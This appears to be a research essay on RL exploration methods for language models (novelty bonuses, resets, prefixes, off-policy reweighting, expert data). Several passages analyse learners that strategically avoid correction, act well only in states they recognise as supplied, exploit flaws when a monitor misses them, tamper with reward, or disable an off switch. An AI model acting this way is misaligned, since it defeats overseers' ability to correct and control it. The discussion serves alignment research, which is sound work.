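Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, train one or more explorers with an RND bonus and use their answers to teach a separate student. They keep only the shortest correct answer to each problem and discard answers that run too long or repeat themselves. The student first trains on the answers that remain, then goes through ordinary reinforcement learning with no bonus. The first stage is off-policy because the explorers wrote the answers.

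These are the averages for Qwen3-1.7B on five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Correct on one attempt | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 43.4% | 73.8% |
| DAPO | 45.6% | 74.6% |
| DAPO with a novelty bonus | 45.1% | 74.4% |
| DAPO for four times as many steps | 47.3% | 76.2% |
| Explorers and student, over several rounds | 51.8% | 83.0% |

Adding the bonus directly to DAPO made the model slightly worse at mathematics. It also lowered the model's performance on general benchmarks below the starting model's, because a reward for correct mathematics doesn't detect damage to other knowledge. The student avoided this damage.

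The student's improvement from 73.8% to 83.0% is the strongest evidence here that exploration can expand the set of problems a model can solve, as well as slow the narrowing. But 64 attempts is few, and the starting model might solve many of the same problems if given thousands.

A less encouraging result comes from *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), in which a search agent got a bonus for retrieving a set of passages that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. The agent solved four new problems but could no longer solve three others, a smaller net gain than from training without the bonus. *Poly-EPO* (Orney, Hamid and colleagues, 2026) rewards whole sets of answers for being both accurate and varied in their reasoning, and reports that its models solve more problems over repeated attempts.

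### Paying only for correct novelty

A model can earn a novelty bonus for any new answer, including nonsense. Punjwani and Goldblum found that training became unstable when they gave the bonus to every answer, so they gave it only to correct ones. *ExTra* and *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) use the same restriction.

This restriction makes a bonus much less useful for correcting bad behaviour. If the learner in the room gets a bonus only when it does the good act, it collects the bonus on 1% of visits, so the bonus would have to exceed 98, instead of 0.98, to make entering worthwhile. Such bonuses help keep several successful routes available, but they give a model little reason to enter states where it almost always fails.

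These experiments measured how many problems a model could solve and how varied its answers were. A model that keeps trying different openings will visit more states in which training could correct it, but none of the experiments measured whether exploration corrected a bad disposition.

### When visits make things worse

A visit leads to a correction only if the reward in that state is right. Suppose the bad act gives −1 when a monitor catches it and +2 when the monitor misses it, while the good act always gives +1. If the monitor catches a share *d* of the bad acts, their average reward is 2 − 3*d*. When *d* is below one third, the bad act earns more than the good one, and each extra visit strengthens the bad habit on average, so the learner behaves worse than if it had never visited the state.

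Exploration also makes a model more likely to sample unwanted behaviour it would otherwise never have shown. If exploration makes a one-in-100,000 harmful answer 20 times as common, the chance that 1,500 answers include it rises from about 1.5% to about 26%. When the reward favours such answers, training can then reinforce them.

A state in which the agent controls its own reward is an extreme case. *Disentangling Shard Theory into Atomic Claims* describes how a strong exploration bonus could lead a very capable agent to such a state. The agent would have to learn that it is in training, become curious about what happens if it sets its reward to a high value, and be able to do so. Its curiosity would also have to suppress any thought about how the resulting update would change its goals. The essay calls this story plausible but notes that all of these conditions must hold at once.

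In Turner and Einhorn's *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, an agent can eat pizza for a reward of 10 or tamper with its reward for 100. Once it has tried tampering, ordinary policy gradient training can keep strengthening that choice without limit. Turner doubts that practical algorithms would try tampering, but a bonus for trying everything would make them more likely to.

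Some visits do harm even if the training signal is perfect. A commenter on Turner and Einhorn's post gives the example of breaking a leg to see what happens, which may leave the learner unable to try anything else. In the room, with one update of step size 0.1 per visit, the learner would do the bad act about 510 times before the habit fell to 50%. That many repetitions may be acceptable in a simulation, but not if the bad act deletes someone's files.

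### When the learner influences its own exploration

A learner that avoids a state strategically might deliberately adapt to these methods, while one whose habit persists passively won't. How well the strategic learner could succeed depends on how much of the exploration it controls.

The learner can't easily undo an exploration floor if the training program chooses the random actions. It can't refuse a forced visit to a state, and if it behaves well there, training reinforces that behaviour. This works less well if the learner can tell forced visits from ordinary ones, because it might then behave well only on the forced ones. A floor on single tokens is also weaker than a floor on whole plans, since a language model can often return to its usual course after one unexpected word.

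Bonuses leave more to the learner because it chooses how to earn them. It can vary its wording but keep the same approach, which Punjwani and Goldblum warn can happen in ordinary training too. Song and colleagues guard against a similar shortcut by excluding the final answer's tokens from the update, so the model can't earn the bonus just by learning to write a different answer after the same reasoning. A learner could also forgo the bonus by never entering the room, which would leave training with no visits to reinforce.

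Some optimistic methods have a separate planner choose the actions, and the learner can't override it. Others only add a bonus to the learner's reward, and the learner can respond to that bonus in the same ways as before. A policy cover limits the learner differently, because a policy in training can't change what its predecessors did. But if all of those predecessors also stayed out of the room, the cover doesn't reach it, and the algorithm again depends on its bonus to get the learner inside.

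## Supplying the states and the data from outside

A developer who knows about the room can start some training episodes inside it instead of waiting for the learner to walk in. This supplies the missing state but leaves the choice of action to the learner. The developer can also train the learner on someone else's visits to the room. These supply the actions as well, which helps if the learner almost never tries the right one, but the learner then trains on choices it didn't make.

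### Starting the learner in the room

In textbook reinforcement learning, "exploring starts" means that an episode can start in any state with any possible first action. A reset instead puts the learner in a chosen state, often one saved from an earlier run or a demonstration, and the current policy takes over.

For the learner that enters the room once in 1,000 episodes and does the bad act 99% of the time, starting 10% of episodes in the room raises the visit rate from 0.001 to about 0.101 and makes the corrective gradient about 100 times larger. The probability of the bad act, *q*, falls to 0.5 after roughly 540 units of time. By then the chance of entering from the door has dropped a little further, to about 0.0007, because training on the other 90% of episodes has continued to discourage entry. Once *q* is below 0.5, training reinforces entry too, without a bonus. The chance of entering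 climbs back to one half after about another 1,700 units.

A reset works no matter how many doors stand in front of the room, and even if the learner has a good reason to stay out. In the garden example, the habit took 8,400 units to fall from 90% to 50%. With 10% of episodes starting in the room, the same drop takes about 70 units. The learner still goes to the garden, but it would now behave better in the room.

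Resets require an environment that the developer can put into a chosen state. This is easy in most games and simulators but usually impossible with a patient or a customer. It is easiest with a language model, because the state is a piece of text.

### Starting partway through a solution

Supplying openings in Countdown showed what a model could still do after them. Several methods from 2026 also supply openings, but during training. They give the model a hard problem and the beginning of a correct solution, called a prefix, and reinforce the continuations that succeed. These methods don't train the model to write the prefix, so they update only on actions the model generated.

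Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reuse your FLOPs*, took 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had failed in all 512 attempts. They kept sampling until they had one correct solution to each problem, cut each solution at three random points between 40% and 80% of its length, and trained on the resulting prefixes together with the original problems. Final accuracy on the original problems, without prefixes, was over 45 percentage points higher than with the strongest alternative, supervised training on the same solutions followed by reinforcement learning. The method also reached the same reward with half as much computation, including the computation used to find the solutions. On the AIME 2025 competition problems, single-attempt accuracy rose from 38.2% to 61.3%.

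The prefixes provably don't change which policy is best, as long as the solutions are correct and some single policy could produce all of them. In the worst case, only one long sequence of actions earns a reward, and ordinary training needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the sequence's length. With prefixes, the learner can master the last steps first and work backwards, so the number grows only polynomially.

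Surprisingly, accuracy on the original problems improved even when the model trained only on prefixed ones. This is possible because the model uses the same parameters for both. Accuracy improved more slowly when all the prefixes were very long. The model also learned to depart from the prefixes. In one problem, following the prefixes, it mentioned one theorem in almost 90% of its early answers, then gradually replaced it with another that it had used less than 2% of the time. Because the learner chooses its own actions, it can find out that a supplied approach is a poor one.

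In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) attribute the transfer to overlap between the states the model visits with and without a prefix. Models that reason at length often go back over earlier steps, so a model that starts from a prefix may revisit states close to the original problem and learn what to do there. To test this, they told the model not to restate or refer to any part of the prefix. It then did better on problems with prefixes and worse on the same problems without them, as the explanation predicts.

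Their method uses the shortest prefix of a human-written solution that leads to at least one success. On problems that the model had failed in 128 attempts, they compared this method with using an entropy bonus to encourage exploration. The bonus made the model's output much more random but left about as many problems unsolved as ordinary training did. Adding easier problems made the results worse because training mostly improved the model on problems it was already solving. Prefixes increased the number of problems solved.

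How long should the prefix be? If it is too short, every answer still fails. If it is too long, every answer succeeds, and the advantages are zero again. Beliaev adjusts the length every ten updates to keep the success rate near 50%, where fewer than 1% of groups of eight answers are uniform. Near the end of training, the prefixes shrink to nothing. These are results for Qwen3-1.7B on 1,000 held-out problems, with equal training budgets:

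| Training | Correct on one attempt |
|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 22.8% |
| GRPO | 30.1% |
| Supervised training, then GRPO | 33.1% |
| Fixed prefix lengths | 36.2% |
| Adjusted prefix lengths | 48.2% |

The budgets do not include calibrating the prefixes beforehand. Given no prefix and one attempt per problem, the trained model solved about 17% of the problems it had originally failed in all 16 attempts.

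A hint can also be used to find an answer and then removed for training. In *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026), the model first tries a problem unaided, then tries again with part of a reference solution in its prompt. The program keeps the hinted answer only if it scores higher than all the unaided ones, and the model then trains on it as a response to the original prompt. If an unaided answer succeeds once in 1,000 attempts and a hinted one three times in ten, four of each have a 76% chance of including at least one success, compared with 0.8% for eight unaided answers.

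For a simplified model with two possible responses, Phan and colleagues prove that the time to learn grows like log(1/*p*) with hints and at least like 1/*p* without them, where *p* is the initial success rate. If *p* falls from one in 1,000 to one in a million, log(1/*p*) doubles and 1/*p* grows a thousandfold. The proof assumes that a strong enough hint always gives the model a reasonable chance of success.

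All of these experiments concern skills. The closest evidence for dispositions comes from the recovery examples in safety training, which also started the model partway through an answer but supplied the right continuation.

### Reweighting someone else's data

Suppose the developer has records of another policy, β, that does visit the room. The policy gradient needs averages over the learner's own behaviour, so the program has to correct for the difference. Importance weighting does this by multiplying each recorded step by how much more often the learner would have produced it:

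$$\nabla_\theta J\;\propto\;\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\!\left[\frac{d^{\pi}(s)}{d^{\beta}(s)}\cdot\frac{\pi_\theta(a\mid s)}{\beta(a\mid s)}\;A^{\pi}(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)\right]$$

Here the average is over β's data. The first ratio corrects for the difference in how often the two policies visit the state, and the second for the difference in how often they take the action there.

Suppose β enters the room in half of its episodes and does each act half the time. For the learner with *p* = 0.001 and *q* = 0.99, the state ratio in the room is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the action ratio is 1.98 for the bad act and 0.02 for the good one. With these ratios, the formula gives a derivative for the bad act of −0.00002, exactly the on-policy value. The room appears in the data 500 times as often as before, but the weights cancel the increase. Correct importance weighting therefore reproduces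 the on-policy gradient, which was already too small in the room to correct the policy.

Many practical methods leave out the state ratio and keep only the action ratio. In the room, this gives a derivative of −0.0099, 500 times larger. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient with State Distribution Correction*, argue against leaving it out. In their tests on balancing a pole and treating simulated HIV patients, estimating the state ratio from the data produced much better policies. The two results are compatible, because extra weight on a rare state doesn't affect the other states in a table, but in a network it can make the learner worse elsewhere.

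Neither version helps if β never enters the room, or enters but never takes the good action, because the data then contain no examples of that action to reweight. Liu and colleagues therefore assume that, for at least one optimal policy, the data include every state and action it uses. Their algorithm treats any state-action pair missing from the data as leading to a dead end with zero reward forever. Since rewards in their setting are never negative, this never overestimates the value of an unrecorded action, but it also gives the learner no reason to try one.

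The weights can also be extremely noisy. A common way to correct for a whole sequence is to multiply the action ratios of all its steps. If β picks each of two tokens half the time and the learner picks them 60% and 40% of the time, each ratio is 1.2 or 0.8. The variance of the product is about 50 after 100 tokens and about 10¹⁷ after 1,000. Almost every sequence then has a negligible weight, and a few sequences dominate the estimate.

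Developers usually cap the weights, which makes the gradient wrong even with unlimited data. *Off-Policy RL* shows that capping can turn part of the update into imitation of whoever produced the data. In the extreme case, the learner uses no weights and keeps training on the same data. If β gives a 1-point answer 70% of the time and a 2-point answer 30% of the time, this learner ends up giving the better answer only 46% of the time. Setlur and colleagues tried capped weights on their correct solutions. Some tokens were so unlikely under the current model that their weights were around 0.001, and the size of the gradient later spiked, which is a sign of unstable training.

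### Old visits in a replay buffer

A replay buffer can contain visits to the room from before the learner began to avoid it. If the learner used to enter the room in half of its episodes, a buffer of 1,000 episodes holds about 500 visits, of which about five include the good act. Those five may be enough for a Q-learner to discover that the good act gives a reward of +1.

But the buffer has a limited size. If the learner enters the state once in 1,000 episodes, then after another 1,000 episodes the buffer holds about one visit, most likely with the bad act. The buffer also doesn't help if no earlier visit included the good act. Replay goes back even less far in language models because, according to Setlur and colleagues, practical systems use data only from the last few rounds of training.

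### An expert who labels the states

In imitation learning, the learner trains to copy an expert's actions. This can be much faster than reinforcement. In the room at *q* = 0.99, the policy gradient pushes the logit by about 0.02 per visit on average, while training to copy the good act pushes it by 0.99. With a step size of 0.1, the habit falls to 50% after about 56 demonstrations, compared with 540 visits in which the learner acts for itself.

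However, an expert's data cover only the states the expert visits. A learner that copies a driver and has a 1% chance of making a mistake at each step has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. A mistake may take it somewhere the driver never goes, where it has no example of how to get back.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell addressed this with DAgger, which they introduced in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) and tested on steering in a racing game and on *Super Mario Bros.* According to *Inspiration Learning through Preferences* (2018), each round has three steps:

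1. A mixture of the expert and the learner acts and collects states.
2. The expert labels each of those states with the action it would take.
3. The learner trains on all the labelled states collected so far.

This puts the learner's own mistakes into the training data, together with the right response to them. It doesn't add states that the learner avoids. In the room example, the early rounds would still include the room, because an expert would go in every time. But the data would lack states that both the learner and the expert avoid, such as the middle of a harmful answer that neither would begin.

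### Expert answers in failing groups

When every answer in a GRPO group fails, a developer can insert a correct one from elsewhere. *MAG* (Gan, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this with a 9-billion-parameter agent that carries out tasks on websites. Ten earlier attempts to train the agent with ordinary GRPO, with various changes to the rewards and task order, brought no lasting improvement. GPT-5.5, a much stronger model, then attempted each of the 407 training tasks twice and solved 139 of them at least once. For those 139 tasks, the researchers added up to two of GPT-5.5's successful runs to six of the agent's own. If all six of the agent's runs fail and two from GPT-5.5 are added, each successful run gets an advantage of +0.75 and each failure gets −0.25, so the group produces an update again.

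The agent's success rate on 174 test tasks rose from 6.9% to 13.2%. It solved 17 tasks it had failed before and failed 6 it had solved. The share of tasks it could solve within six attempts also rose, from 14.4% to 21.3%, so it hadn't just become more consistent. But this was a single training run, and a second version of the agent, which clicked on screen coordinates instead of numbered elements, barely improved. On tasks that took more than eight steps in the demonstrations, every version stayed below 3%, while the stronger commercial models solved 20% to 38%.

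GPT-5.5's token probabilities weren't available, so Gan and colleagues couldn't compute true importance weights. Instead, they compared the agent's new probability for each token with its earlier one, as though the agent had written the expert's answer itself. This avoids the cancellation in the room example, but the update no longer follows the gradient of the agent's own expected reward.

Inserting the answer isn't always an improvement. Wang, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Reference Guidance and Free Generation in Trajectory Rollouts for Reasoning RL*, compared several ways to rescue failing groups with Qwen3-4B. They tested it on 150 competition problems, with 12 attempts at each:

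| What happens when every answer in a group fails | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| The program inserts the reference solution | 85 |
| The model tries eight more times | 90 |
| Nothing (ordinary GRPO) | 96 |
| The model continues from prefixes of the reference | 101 |

Inserting the reference did worse than doing nothing. The differences are small, and it's odd that eight extra attempts would hurt, so chance probably plays some part. But single-attempt accuracy was also lower with inserted references (28.4%) than with prefixes (41.1%).

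Wang and colleagues explain this by comparing each inserted answer with the correct answers that the model would write itself. A reference to which the model assigns very low probability is far from those answers. Replacing part of it with the model's own continuation brings it closer. The benefit depends mainly on the chance that the model produces a different correct continuation, multiplied by how improbable the replaced part of the reference is under the model. Keeping a longer prefix of the reference makes success more likely but leaves less to replace.

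### When a supervisor overrides the action

A supervisor can also step in while the learner is acting. Suppose the supervisor replaces every bad act in the room with the good one. Each visit now earns +1, so training makes the learner enter the room more often. The effect on the habit depends on whether the program credits the learner's original act or the supervisor's replacement.

If the algorithm credits the act the learner chose, the bad act seems to earn +1, like the good act. Both advantages are then zero, so the habit stays at 99%. If the algorithm credits the act that took place, the estimated value of the good act rises to +1, while the estimate for the bad act doesn't change because nobody carries it out any more. A learner that picks the act with the highest estimate will then switch if it already rated the bad act below +1.

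Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, studied this question for several algorithms. In one of their experiments, an agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation or in reality, and in either place it can complete the task honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing it earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting the flaw earns one point more. If the agent goes to reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task, for a reward of −3. These were the results in all 100 runs:

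| Algorithm | Goes to | In simulation | In reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit |
| Evolution strategies | Reality | Completes the task | Exploits |

Virtual Sarsa values the next step using the action the policy would pick, while Empirical Sarsa uses the action actually taken, after any override. Virtual Sarsa therefore learns as though the supervisor didn't exist, as does Q-learning, and the supervisor stops both every time. Empirical Sarsa learns that going to reality ends badly, so it stays in the simulation, where nobody intervenes.

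With Empirical Sarsa, as in the room, the agent avoids the place where the supervisor would stop it and keeps its tendency to exploit the flaw there. Resets alone wouldn't fix this, because the agent already landed in reality throughout training when the environment reversed its choice, which happened 10% of the time. It didn't learn from those visits because the algorithm counted the −3 against aborting, the action that was executed, rather than against the attempt to exploit.

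Evolution strategies score a whole policy by its total reward and don't credit individual actions. They found the policy that earns the most, which behaves well in the simulation so that it can exploit the flaw in reality. Langlois and Everitt prefer Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa here because those agents at least make the flaw obvious to the supervisor. In a separate test with an off switch, Empirical Sarsa and evolution strategies learned to disable the switch, but Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

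Their proofs of what the first three algorithms learn require every action to take place infinitely often in every state. An override can break that condition by preventing some actions from ever happening, even if the learner explores at random.

### Knowing what to supply

Resets and demonstrations cover only the states that somebody thought to include. Any correct solution to a mathematics problem shows which states matter, but for an unwanted disposition the developer has to guess which situations bring it out, and the most worrying ones may be ones nobody has imagined. The reward also has to be right in the supplied states. Beliaev's method, for instance, needs a reliable check of the final answer, and Beliaev tested it only on mathematics.

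A supplied state may also differ from the one it stands for. Before each round of training, Gan and colleagues had to restore their websites from saved copies and log in to every account again, because expired logins silently lowered the success rate. An agent trained with expired logins would have learned to deal with a login page. Similarly, a language model trained on prefixes it would never have written may learn a new way to continue text it didn't write, but still continue its own text as before. The experiment with the instruction not to restate the prefix shows a mild form of this.

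However, prefixes don't have to differ from what the model would write itself. Setlur and colleagues took theirs from the model's own rare successes. Prefixes from a different family of models worked about as well, which suggests that the source doesn't matter much, at least for mathematics.

A learner trained on an expert's actions may also copy their surface form without gaining the ability behind them. Before using reinforcement learning, Gan and colleagues trained their agent on correct demonstrations. The share of its steps that followed the required format rose from 19% to about 97%, but its success rate fell from 8.0% to 6.9%, and it learned to declare tasks finished too early. Every demonstration ends with such a declaration, so an agent can learn to copy it without checking whether the task is done. Similarly, supervised training on correct solutions left Setlur and colleagues' model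 with so little randomness that later reinforcement learning mostly sharpened what it already did.

### Compared with exploration

| Method | Must the learner choose to go there? | Must it try the good act itself? | What someone else provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced random actions | No | No | Nothing |
| Novelty bonus | Yes | Yes | A measure of novelty |
| Replay buffer | Yes, at some earlier time | Yes, at some earlier time | Nothing |
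| Resets and prefixes | No | Yes | The state |
| DAgger | Yes, unless the expert goes there | No | The right action |
| Expert trajectories | No | No | The states and the actions |

Forced random actions rarely get a learner through more than a few doors, although they look best in this table. For a learner with a passive habit, resets are usually the better choice when the developer knows the state, because they work whatever the reason for the avoidance and don't require a bonus large enough to outweigh the penalty. Exploration is still necessary for states that nobody knows about, but once it finds a state, resets can return the learner there hundreds of times.

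A reset can put a learner in a state it strategically avoids, even if it would forgo a bonus for going there. But the learner still chooses its actions in that state. If it takes the bad action every time and accepts the penalty, the advantage is zero and its behavior doesn't change. Expert trajectories prevent this by including the good action in the data whether or not the learner tries it.

As with forced visits, the learner could also behave well only in states that it recognises as supplied. A passive learner can do the same, since a network can learn, without any plan, to treat supplied states differently from those it reaches itself. In both cases, a test that starts the learner in the room in the usual way will miss the problem. Supplied states are harder to recognise if they come from the learner's own earlier attempts, but this is possible only if the learner has been in the room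 before.
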